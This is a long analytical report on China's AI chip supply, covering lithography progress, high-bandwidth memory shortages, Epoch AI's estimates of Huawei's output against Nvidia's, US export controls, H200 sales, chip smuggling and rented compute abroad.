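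The government wants working chips from the Shenzhen prototype by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. The AI Futures Project expects large-scale commercial production only in the late 2030s. Both timelines could be right, because working chips can come years before large-scale production. ASML built its first working prototype in 2001, but chips made on its machines did not reach the market until 2019. The AI Futures Project compares China's prototype to ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 to 2008. TSMC used EUV for 5 nm chips 12 to 14 years after those machines, and the same interval for China gives 2037 to 2039.

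One company's history is weak evidence, and China has advantages that ASML lacked. It knows which approach works, can hire people who have done it, and does not need to make a profit. AI may also speed up the simulation and software work. If these advantages halved the time, large-scale production would begin in the early 2030s. But China's suppliers of mirrors, lasers and light-sensitive coatings are much weaker than ASML's were, and a delay in any one of these parts could delay the whole machine. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University in South Korea, quoted in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), suspects that China publicizes its prototypes partly to persuade Washington that export controls are pointless.

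### Controls on chipmaking machines

No EUV machine has ever reached a customer in China, but the rules on DUV machines are looser. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, and some Chinese factories can still buy ASML's NXT:1980Di, an immersion machine that can make 7 nm chips with multipatterning. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* attributes China's 7 nm chips to ASML machines that companies stockpiled before the rules tightened. The controls have therefore limited the density of Chinese chips more than the number of wafers China can process.

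Stockpiling was easy because Washington's allies often copied its rules six months late or not at all. Chinese companies used the gap to order years' worth of equipment, according to Patel and colleagues. They also now buy more domestic machines, which made up 35% of Chinese factories' purchases in 2025. Beijing requires at least half of the equipment for new capacity to be domestic. In lithography the domestic share was only 18%, mostly machines for older chips and packaging.

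Domestic immersion machines would matter most in the next few years. The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported in July that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making them. The company plans to make about five this year and 20 in 2027, while ASML ships about 130 a year. The first will go to SMIC and two other chipmakers for testing. The design resembles a machine ASML introduced in 2008, and some important parts still come from Japan. A month earlier, the AI Futures Project expected Chinese machines to be making 7 nm chips at commercial scale in the mid-2030s. The July report points to an earlier date only if the new machines pass their tests, and their speed and accuracy are not public.

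Congress is considering a much stricter policy. The MATCH Act would ban selling immersion machines to SMIC, Huawei and three other Chinese chipmakers, and servicing the ones they already own. A House committee approved it in April, according to bin.ua's *Конкурент ASML*, but it had not become law by mid-October. It would have to be reintroduced if the current Congress ended in January without passing it.

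A ban on new machines would slow SMIC's expansion without reducing what it makes now. The ban on servicing would be more damaging, because lithography machines need regular maintenance and spare parts, and every advanced chip made in China depends on ASML's. Output might fall gradually, since Chinese factories have been lining up independent engineers and gray-market parts. ASML's finance chief argues that the law would push China to build its own machines, according to The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's*. ASML has an interest in saying so, but the argument is partly convincing. Chinese chipmakers have avoided domestic lithography machines because ASML's are better. A ban would force them to use the domestic ones, which can improve only if factories use them.

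Loosening the rules on DUV machines would let China make more wafers within a year or two, but few extra AI chips as long as memory is the limit. Loosening them on EUV machines would let SMIC make much denser chips, but that would take years, since ASML began shipping its first EUV machine for high-volume production in 2017 and TSMC, a more experienced chipmaker than SMIC, started 5 nm production with EUV in 2020.

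According to Patel and colleagues, Beijing asked Washington in the 2025 trade talks to relax controls on memory, but not on lithography machines. They took this as a sign that Beijing, like them, saw memory as the bottleneck. Beijing may also have thought that Washington would never agree to sell EUV lithography machines, or wanted to protect the Chinese companies trying to build them.

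## High-bandwidth memory and the total output of Chinese AI chips

Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia this year, according to Epoch AI. The main reason is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SMIC can probably make enough dies for Huawei's AI chips, but Huawei has nearly used up its stockpile of foreign HBM, and Chinese HBM production has barely begun. If that production grows as planned, by 2028 the low performance of each Huawei chip will limit the company about as much as memory does.

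### What HBM does and why it is hard to make

An AI chip keeps a model's weights in memory and reads them repeatedly. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of dies made of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers, placed beside the chip's logic dies. Thousands of tiny wires in a thin slab of silicon connect the two. Memory elsewhere on the circuit board has far fewer connections, so data arrives more slowly and the logic dies sit idle until it arrives.

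How much slow memory matters depends on the work. A chatbot first processes the user's whole question at once, a stage engineers call prefill. Slow memory does little harm here because the chip does a lot of arithmetic on each piece of data it reads. The model then writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, a stage called decode. The chip has to read the weights again for each token, so slow memory does more harm.

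If a chip must read 100 gigabytes of weights for every token, Huawei's Ascend 950PR, whose memory delivers 1.6 terabytes a second, can read them 16 times a second. The Ascend 950DT has the same logic dies but faster memory, at 4 terabytes a second, so it can read them 40 times a second. Each read can serve many users, but no user can receive tokens much faster than these rates.

To make HBM, a factory grinds DRAM wafers down to a few hundredths of a millimeter, etches holes through the silicon and fills them with copper. It then lines up the dies and joins them with tiny solder bumps. The dies in the middle of the stack are hard to cool, and one bad layer can ruin the stack. If 98% of layers are good, about 85% of eight-layer stacks work, but if 85% of layers are good, only about 27% do. Factories test dies before stacking them, but small faults still greatly reduce the share of stacks that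 work.

US export controls cover the machines that fill the holes in high-bandwidth memory chips with copper. But Japan's Tokyo Electron can still sell China the machines that etch the holes, and CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, stockpiled years' worth of equipment in 2024, according to Patel and colleagues.

### The stockpile of foreign HBM

The United States announced its controls on HBM on December 2, 2024, and gave companies until the end of the month to comply. Samsung, which had struggled to sell its HBM to Western AI chip companies, shipped 7 million stacks to China that month, by Patel and colleagues' count. Earlier shipments and other suppliers brought China's total to 13 million stacks, enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs, which use eight stacks each.

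Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had about 2.8 million of these stacks left at the start of 2026, enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. It assumes that Huawei got 80% of the stacks, or 10.4 million, and that a fifth of chips fail in packaging. In late 2024 and 2025 Huawei made about 300,000 of its older 910Bs, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs. Those chips contain about 6.1 million stacks, so with packaging failures Huawei would have used about 7.6 million to make them.

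Epoch AI adds another 150,000 because it thinks Huawei used smuggled memory for some of its 2025 chips and so saved part of the stockpile. This brings its estimate for 2026 to 430,000 910Cs, which would use up the stockpile.

### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. The table shows Epoch's breakdown of that total by where the chips' memory comes from.

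| Chip and memory | Chips | H100-equivalents per chip | Total H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR, ordinary memory | 750,000 | 0.51 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C, old foreign HBM | 430,000 | 0.79 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT, Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.51 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT, smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.51 | 40,000 |
| All | 1.5 million | 0.59 | 880,000 |

The 950's rating is its 8-bit speed, 1,000 trillion calculations a second, divided by the H100's 1,979 trillion. Epoch AI's total implies a rating of 0.79 for the 910C.

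Half of the chips are 950PRs, which Huawei designed for prefill. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR uses a cheaper type of DRAM, because a purported photograph shows the memory too far from the logic dies to be HBM. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) calls the memory HBM, and Huawei uses that name for its own designs. The 950PR's memory is half as fast as the 910C's.

Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips worth 23 million H100-equivalents, or 3.9 each. Huawei's share is therefore:

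(1.5 ÷ 5.9) × (0.59 ÷ 3.9) ≈ 0.25 × 0.15 ≈ 3.8%

Nvidia makes about four times as many chips as Huawei, and each has roughly seven times the computing power, so the total computing power of Nvidia's output is about 26 times that of Huawei's. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges, Huawei's share reaches only 6%.

Some of Epoch AI's choices favor Huawei. The 910C has no built-in support for 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, so Epoch AI rates it against the H100 at 16 bits. On work that an H100 can do at 8 bits, a 910C would be worth only about half as much, which would lower Huawei's total to about 710,000. Huawei's software is also less mature than Nvidia's, so customers probably get less of the chips' rated computing power. DeepSeek could not complete a training run on Ascend chips, even after Huawei sent engineers to help.

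### How the estimate compares with other counts

The best check so far is shipment data from the research firm IDC. The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* reports that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. To reach 1.5 million, Huawei would need to ship about 930,000 in the second half, 60% more than in the first. That is possible, because the 950DT was not due until the fourth quarter. If the second half only matched the first, Huawei would ship 1.14 million chips, and with the same mix their total compute would be just under 3% of Nvidia's.

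Earlier forecasts were lower. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies of all kinds, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. Each 910C uses two dies, so the plan would have left up to about 400,000 dies for other chips, for a total of at most about 1 million chips.

Patel and colleagues were more pessimistic, predicting in September 2025 that Huawei could not make even 1 million chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM. They thought CXMT would produce only about 2 million HBM stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They estimated that SMIC could have supplied dies for more than 5 million.

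They were probably close on Chinese HBM, since Epoch AI expects it to supply 240,000 chips. But Huawei's shipments nearly doubled in the first half of the year, although they had expected output to fall. They knew that Huawei could use slower memory but dismissed it as unsuitable for leading models. They may still be right about what such chips can do, since Huawei uses them for prefill but still needs HBM for decode and most training.

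### CXMT's slow start

Chinese HBM is the least certain part of the 2026 estimate. In October, The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun making small quantities of HBM3E, the type in many of Nvidia's current chips. But Reuters' sources said limited production would start within the next two months, according to The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. Only 20% to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E is usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix of South Korea, the market leader. In tests, CXMT's version performed more like the older HBM3.

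Tom's Hardware concluded that no Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume. Epoch AI also expects some output from XMC, a smaller company, but Tom's Hardware found no confirmed production on XMC's HBM line. Huawei does not say who makes its HBM. CXMT has sent Huawei samples of HBM3 and may be supplying more than outsiders know.

If none of the 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM were finished in 2026, Huawei's total would fall to about 760,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.3% of Nvidia's. The comparison with Nvidia for that year therefore depends little on CXMT, but later years will depend on it heavily because the stockpile of foreign HBM will be gone.

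Epoch AI's figure for Chinese HBM is low partly because of timing. It uses SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT will raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026. With the five-month lag that Epoch AI assumes, chips completed in 2026 contain memory from wafers that CXMT started between August 2025 and July 2026. If production rose steadily, that would be about 100,000 wafers, compared with 360,000 in a full year at the December 2026 rate.

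CXMT has plenty of factory space for more HBM, since its three factories can each process about 100,000 wafers a month. But ordinary DRAM is in short supply worldwide and very profitable for the company. CXMT made a profit of 132 billion yuan (about $19.6 billion) in the first nine months of 2026, after a loss a year earlier, and its gross margin in the first half was about 85%. Most of its HBM output is currently unusable, so every wafer it moves to HBM probably costs it money. How quickly it switches may depend on how hard Beijing pushes.

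CXMT is still preparing to expand. It raised 57.9 billion yuan in its Shanghai listing in July, and an HBM packaging plant there is due by the end of the year. Cambricon and Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, are testing CXMT's HBM3E and plan to use it next year if the trials succeed, according to Asianet Newsable's *China's CXMT starts HBM3E production amid US semiconductor curbs*. People familiar with CXMT say it is three to five years behind the leaders, and Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research called its HBM "unproven at scale". Mass production could begin in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*.

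### Where the Ascend 950DT stands

The 950DT is the chip that most needs HBM, and few seem to be in use so far. The first computing cluster built with it began operating in mid-November and serves foreign customers, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). The cluster cost 1 billion yuan, about $150 million. Epoch AI guesses that a 950DT sells for about $20,000, so the entire budget would buy only about 7,500 chips.

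Demand is much greater than that. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs at a data center in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. That is half of the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Huawei said in September that tests of the chip had gone well and that many Chinese developers would start training models on it next year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*. It also admitted it could not make enough chips for the Chinese market.

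The memory shortage is raising AI chip prices. Reuters reported that Huawei, Cambricon and two smaller designers have charged 20% to 50% more for AI chips as memory costs have risen.

### Smuggled memory

Huawei has also moved up the launch of its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year. It has told some customers that the chip will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and asked some of them to find that memory themselves. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) takes this from a report by The Information, which spoke to smugglers and Huawei customers. If the report is right, Huawei does not expect CXMT to supply enough HBM for its best chip next year.

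The smugglers use a gap in the American rules. Washington bans exports of standalone HBM but classifies a finished package by its processor's computing power. One smuggler designs processors that are too weak to be useful in data centers. Packaging companies in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia attach HBM to them, and the packages go to Hong Kong as harmless chips. Couriers carry them over the border in luggage and cars. Workshops on the mainland then melt the solder and remove the memory, though many stacks crack or warp.

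A broker in Shenzhen said that one unit of HBM3E cost several hundred dollars a year ago and costs about $4,000 now. The 960DT has 288 GB of memory, so if each unit is a 36 GB stack, the eight stacks for one chip would cost about $32,000, more than Epoch AI's guess at the price of an entire 950DT. The steep price increase suggests that smugglers are falling well short of demand, although the report relies heavily on anonymous dealers and gives no volumes.

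The new prices also cast doubt on part of Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI estimated the amount of smuggled memory from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung chips, assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte. That fits prices a year ago, when a 36 GB stack would have cost $540. At $4,000 a stack, the price is about $110 per gigabyte. If the distributors now charge anything close to this, the same revenue would mean far less memory. Epoch AI calls its smuggling figure highly speculative.

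Even large-scale HBM smuggling would not close the gap with Nvidia. Epoch AI considers a scenario in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese factories. Huawei's output would rise to about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11% of Nvidia's. The smuggled memory would cost more than $40 billion at $15 per gigabyte, and Epoch AI considers even that implausible. At today's Shenzhen price, it would cost around $300 billion.

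### From too little memory to weak chips

Epoch AI's longer forecast estimates what Huawei could make using only Chinese HBM. The forecast for 2026 is tiny because it leaves out the 950PRs, the stockpile and the smuggled memory. Epoch AI splits the gap between Huawei and Nvidia into differences in how much usable HBM each company gets and how much computing power it builds per gigabyte of HBM.

| Nvidia's lead over Huawei, with Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 2028 |
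|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | about 200 times | about 100 times |

Epoch AI expects the memory gap to shrink as CXMT improves its yields and expands to 100,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2028, more than three times as many as at the end of this year. Huawei's share of that memory would fall from 75% to 65% as other Chinese designers compete for it. Huawei would still produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, while Nvidia's output would approach 100 million.

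Meanwhile, the gap in computing power per gigabyte more than triples, partly because of Nvidia's progress and partly because of Huawei's own designs. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's main chip in 2028, the Rubin Ultra, to have about 256 GB of memory and perform 38,000 trillion 4-bit calculations a second, or about 150 trillion per gigabyte. The version of Huawei's 950DT that Epoch AI expects this year has 96 GB and performs 2,000 trillion calculations a second, or about 21 trillion per gigabyte. The 960DT doubles the computing power but triples the memory, so it performs only about 14 trillion per gigabyte.

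Huawei would make more H100-equivalents if it put less memory in each chip, and it seems to be trying this in part of its range. The 960PR, due in the third quarter of 2027, will have 192 GB of memory and perform 8,000 trillion 4-bit calculations a second, or about 42 trillion per gigabyte. Its 4-bit speed is twice what Huawei announced last year, according to Tom's Hardware. But its 8-bit speed is the same as the 960DT's, so Epoch AI's measure, which uses 8-bit speed, would not reflect the improvement.

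The forecast for 2028 depends heavily on Nvidia's plans, which are still changing. Early reports put the Rubin Ultra's memory at about 1,000 GB, but recent ones suggest that Nvidia may cut this to as little as 192 GB because HBM is scarce worldwide. With 1,000 GB per chip and the same speed, Nvidia could make only about a quarter as many chips from its memory supply, and its lead over Huawei would be about 25-fold instead of 100-fold.

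### An optimistic case for 2030

China could add much more memory capacity after 2028. Some estimates put its total DRAM production at 1.4 million wafers a month by the end of 2030. In an optimistic case, Epoch AI assumes 2 million, with 30% going to HBM, which would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then make roughly 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, or 12% to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. Nvidia will presumably make more by 2030, so Huawei's output would be a smaller percentage of Nvidia's that year.

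Epoch AI had to guess the specifications of the Ascend 980, the chip it assumes Huawei will be making then. It assumed 384 GB of memory and 16,000 trillion 4-bit calculations a second. Huawei has since announced the same amount of memory and 28,000 trillion, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). However, the chip's 8-bit speed will be 7,200 trillion, below the roughly 8,000 trillion that Epoch AI's guess implied. On Epoch AI's own measure, the new specifications lower the optimistic case by about a tenth, to between 11 and 16 million, though they would raise it by three-quarters for models that run well in 4-bit arithmetic.

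The assumption about wafers matters more. With 1.4 million wafers a month instead of 2 million, the original range would fall to between 8 and 13 million.

### Measuring memory bandwidth instead

For decode, memory bandwidth is often a better guide than H100-equivalents to how much work a chip can do, and Huawei looks stronger by this measure. Epoch AI estimates that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's total memory bandwidth output would be 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028, compared with about 0.5% and 1% for computing power.

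Huawei's 1.5 million chips this year have the combined memory bandwidth of about 1.15 million H100s, or between 5% and 6% of Nvidia's total. The 950PR has a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes a second, the 910C 3.2 and the 950DT 4.

Huawei does better on memory bandwidth because memory speeds have improved more slowly than arithmetic speeds, so being several years behind matters less. Its chips may even offer about as much bandwidth for the price as Nvidia's. Nvidia's B300 provides 8 terabytes a second for about $40,000, and Huawei's 950DT provides half that for about half the price, if Epoch AI has guessed the price correctly. China's goal of spreading AI through its economy requires a lot of decode, so Huawei's chips suit that goal better than their H100-equivalents suggest. Their weak arithmetic is a greater handicap in training frontier models.

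### The other Chinese designers

Epoch AI uses Huawei as a proxy for the whole Chinese industry, which leaves out a growing share of it. According to IDC figures reported in The Standard, T-Head shipped about 140,000 AI chips in the first half of 2026, Cambricon 100,000, Baidu's Kunlunxin 80,000 and Hygon 60,000. Together, these four companies shipped two-thirds as many as Huawei.

The smaller companies face the same shortages. Cambricon wanted to make 500,000 chips in 2026, including up to 300,000 of its best ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. It had expected to make only about 142,000 in 2025, and just one in five of its best chips worked, according to TechRadar's *This Chinese chip giant is boosting production*. At the end of the first half of 2026, Cambricon still needed to ship about 400,000 chips by December to reach its target. Its third-quarter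 revenue was 3.53 billion yuan, while analysts had expected about 6.26 billion. The Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao attributed the weak result to limited manufacturing capacity and a shortage of memory.

Forecasts for the whole Chinese market don't show how much these companies add. The research firm TrendForce expects shipments of high-end AI chips in China to grow 83% this year to 5 million, according to Global Times' *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*, while IDC expects total shipments to grow only 19%. The two firms are presumably counting different kinds of chip.

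If the four companies' chips were as powerful as Huawei's on average, and the proportion stayed the same all year, they would raise Chinese output to about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or 6% of Nvidia's. This is probably too high, because IDC's count seems to include many smaller chips that only run trained models. From 2027, most of these companies will compete with Huawei for the same Chinese HBM, so their growth will partly limit Huawei's.

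Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia uses 52% of the world's HBM this year, and other foreign designers such as Google and AMD use much of the rest. If these companies get about as much computing power from each gigabyte as Nvidia does, including them would nearly double the foreign total. China's share would then be between 3% and 4%, about what Epoch AI found by comparing Huawei with Nvidia alone.

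## Foreign chips: permitted sales, smuggling and rented computing

About two-thirds of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies comes from foreign chips, most of them Nvidia's. Some entered China legally, and smugglers brought in others. Chinese companies rent the largest group in data centers abroad. Washington moved against these rentals in November 2026. Beijing has kept out hundreds of thousands of chips that Washington was willing to let Nvidia sell.

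ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counted the supply by route in April 2026.

| Route | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 0.6 to 1.8 million | 36% |
| Made by Chinese companies | 0.90 million | 0.56 to 1.1 million | 32% |
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 0.46 million | 0.40 to 0.57 million | 16% |
| Smuggled | 0.45 million | 0.19 to 1.35 million | 16% |
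| All | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | 100% |

Legal sales are the easiest to count because chip companies report them to shareholders, while nobody has to report smuggling or renting. To check the total, another ChinaTalk writer estimated that Chinese AI needs about 558,000 H100-equivalents of compute for chatbots, business software, surveillance, model training and other work. If a fifth of China's chips are working at any moment, the total is again 2.8 million. It would be 1.9 million at 30% and 5.6 million at 10%, so the match is partly luck.

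More recent estimates are higher. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, puts the total at 4.6 million, according to ServerNews. According to IFP figures in Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*, rented chips provide nearly a quarter of China's supply and smuggled chips another fifth.

### Four years of American controls

In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licenses, which it rarely granted, for sales of advanced AI chips to China. The rule covered chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed of their connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which computed about as fast as its A100 and H100 but had slower connections. Chinese companies bought about 237,000 A800s and H800s in a year, by ChinaTalk's count.

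The department closed this gap in October 2023 with much stricter limits on calculating speed. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15% of the H200's arithmetic power but very fast memory. China bought about 1.5 million of them. Together they have the arithmetic power of only 224,000 H100s, although an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at running finished models.

Days before leaving office in January 2025, the Biden administration announced worldwide controls on AI chips, with exemptions for certain allies and for small orders. Nvidia called them "unprecedented and misguided", according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce them. In April it had begun requiring licenses to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China, but it reversed itself in July. In August it agreed to let Nvidia and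 AMD sell to China in return for 15% of the revenue, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia’s CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025). By then Beijing was discouraging companies from buying the H20, and sales effectively stopped.

### The H200: approved in Washington, blocked in Beijing

Nvidia's H200 belongs to its Hopper generation, one behind the Blackwell chips that began shipping in late 2024. The Institute for Progress argued against selling it to China because it was almost six times as powerful as the H20 and Huawei did not plan to match it before late 2027. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied for the sales, arguing that the restrictions had not slowed China down. President Trump approved the sales in December 2025.

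The formal rule followed on January 15, 2026. Nvidia could sell China no more than half as many H200s as it sold to American customers for domestic use, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the US government would collect a 25% tariff, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s at about $27,000 each, while Nvidia had 700,000 in stock (TradingPedia's *China Moves to Halt Nvidia H200 Shipments Amid Intensifying Chip Tensions* (2026)). In early January Beijing told the companies to pause their purchases while it considered a quota that would make them buy some Chinese chips as well. A week later it told them to buy H200s only when "necessary", and customs officers told shipping agents that the chips could not enter the country. The Decoder's *China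 reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026) suggests that officials left "necessary" undefined on purpose so they could loosen the policy if Chinese AI fell too far behind.

By May, Washington had cleared about 10 Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but none had arrived (Reuters' *US clears H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026)). Beijing later made some exceptions, and several large internet companies each received about 10,000 H200s. But in November, around 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in licensed Hopper sales to Chinese customers for the quarter that ended on October 25, enough for about 89,000 H200s at the January price. It announced on November 17 that it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason.

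The H200 was therefore stopped at the Chinese border, although Chinese companies had ordered it. They still want Nvidia chips. They have ordered about 6 million of the RTX Pro 5500, a newer and cheaper model, but expect to receive only tens of thousands within four months, according to The Standard's *Nvidia China clients to get 1pc of ordered RTX chips*.

### Why Beijing kept the chips out

An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent because its advantage over the H100 is in memory. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong therefore have about two-thirds as much compute as the chips Huawei will make this year, and about 30 times as much as Liang Wenfeng reportedly said DeepSeek had. If the Chinese government were racing to build AGI, it would surely have let them into mainland China.

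The most common explanation is that Beijing is protecting Chinese chipmakers. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the Senate in April that China's government wanted companies to keep their investment "focused on their own domestic industry". Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand, so it would lose few sales to H200 imports at present, but protection makes more sense over a longer period. Engineers who write software for Nvidia chips today will be reluctant to switch when Huawei has more to sell, and Huawei needs demanding customers to find the faults in its products. The bank UBS expects Chinese companies to supply nearly 90% of the country's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% last year. They will reach that level sooner if customers can't easily buy Nvidia's.

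Beijing also had reason to doubt that the supply would last. Washington banned the H20 and allowed it again within four months, and Nvidia stopped H200 shipments less than a year after their approval. Even a government that badly wanted AGI might not want its laboratories to depend on chips that could be cut off. Some of Reuters' sources thought Beijing might be using the restrictions as leverage in talks with Washington, but there is little other evidence for this.

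The H200 decision is nevertheless weaker evidence that China isn't racing to AGI than it first appears, because Chinese laboratories could use better chips elsewhere. While Beijing was blocking H200s, ByteDance and others were renting Blackwells in Southeast Asia, and Chinese officials often ignored smuggling. The block closed the ordinary domestic market to Nvidia, but the most advanced developers could still use its chips.

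The American rule of November 16 threatens Chinese laboratories' access to rented chips abroad, which makes Beijing's decision about the H200s in Hong Kong harder. If Beijing leaves them there while the laboratories lose their clusters abroad, that will be much stronger evidence that it puts chip independence ahead of frontier AI. If it lets the H200s in, the earlier block will look more like a policy for a time when the laboratories could manage without them.

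### How many chips smugglers have moved

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two methods to estimate that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

One method starts from the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents that court cases and news investigations describe as missing or diverted from the legal supply chain. Epoch AI lowers this number because some allegations may be wrong and some chips may never have reached China. It then raises the estimate to account for undiscovered smuggling, assuming that investigators find about a quarter of the total. If investigators found 100,000 smuggled chips, a detection rate of 25% would imply 400,000 in all, while a rate of 80% would imply 125,000. This method gives a median of 530,000.

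The other method starts from the Chinese black market. Epoch AI multiplies the likely number of dealers, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each sells in a year, about 200 to 12,000. It then adds about a fifth for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The median estimate is 700,000.

Two cases make up nearly nine-tenths of the total documented by the first method. In one, American prosecutors accuse people at the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, about 141,000 H100-equivalents. The indictment specifically alleges that $510 million worth reached China. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought at least 136,000 Nvidia chips for data centers in Southeast Asia. Nvidia's inspectors found only about 86,000 of them, and Epoch AI counts the missing 50,000 as 111,000 H100-equivalents. If those chips turned out to be in a warehouse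 outside China, the documented total would fall to about 171,000 H100-equivalents.

Other estimates are broadly similar. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk's figure of 452,000 H100-equivalents covers 2024 and 2025. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed parts of the CNAS model.

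Customs data provide a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the price in the Supermicro case. Some of these may be the same chips that appear in the court cases, and customs figures also differ for reasons other than smuggling.

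The highest recent estimate, from SemiAnalysis's *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), is that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power ended up in China. At about 1.4 kilowatts for each H100, including cooling, that would be roughly 1.1 million H100s, and more H100-equivalents if many were Blackwells. The estimate is well above Epoch AI's median, but may include chips smuggled in 2026.

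Chinese public records show only a tiny part of the trade. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit, searched government documents covering about six months and found 56 chips bought through research institutions, worth a total of $1.7 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*.

### The investigations and Jensen Huang's testimony

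The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to the company the next month, according to IBTimes UK's *'You Want Us To Believe You're This Naive?'*. The Justice Department is now conducting a criminal investigation. Jensen Huang resigned on November 12, 2026, after reports of an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later.

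On December 3, Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He had insisted for years that there was no evidence of smuggling (Grunewald, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, 2026). He told the senators that the smuggling happened several steps down the supply chain and that Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed but was still investigating (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). He also said he had not believed that Alice Huang was a spy.

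Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had testified to two House committees the day before. Lawmakers said afterwards that he had contradicted Huang, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

The testimony establishes that smuggling happens but doesn't help estimate how much. Nvidia's new software for tracking the location of its chips might help with that if customers have to use it. The committee has authorized a subpoena for Lutnick in case he doesn't appear on December 17 to answer questions about enforcement, according to Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*.

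### Renting chips abroad

Until November, American rules restricted who could buy advanced chips but generally not who could use them over the internet, so a Malaysian company could buy Blackwell chips and rent them to ByteDance. Much of this business is in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Three sites there contain about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at locations linked to Chinese tenants, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. Sites in Johor and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026.

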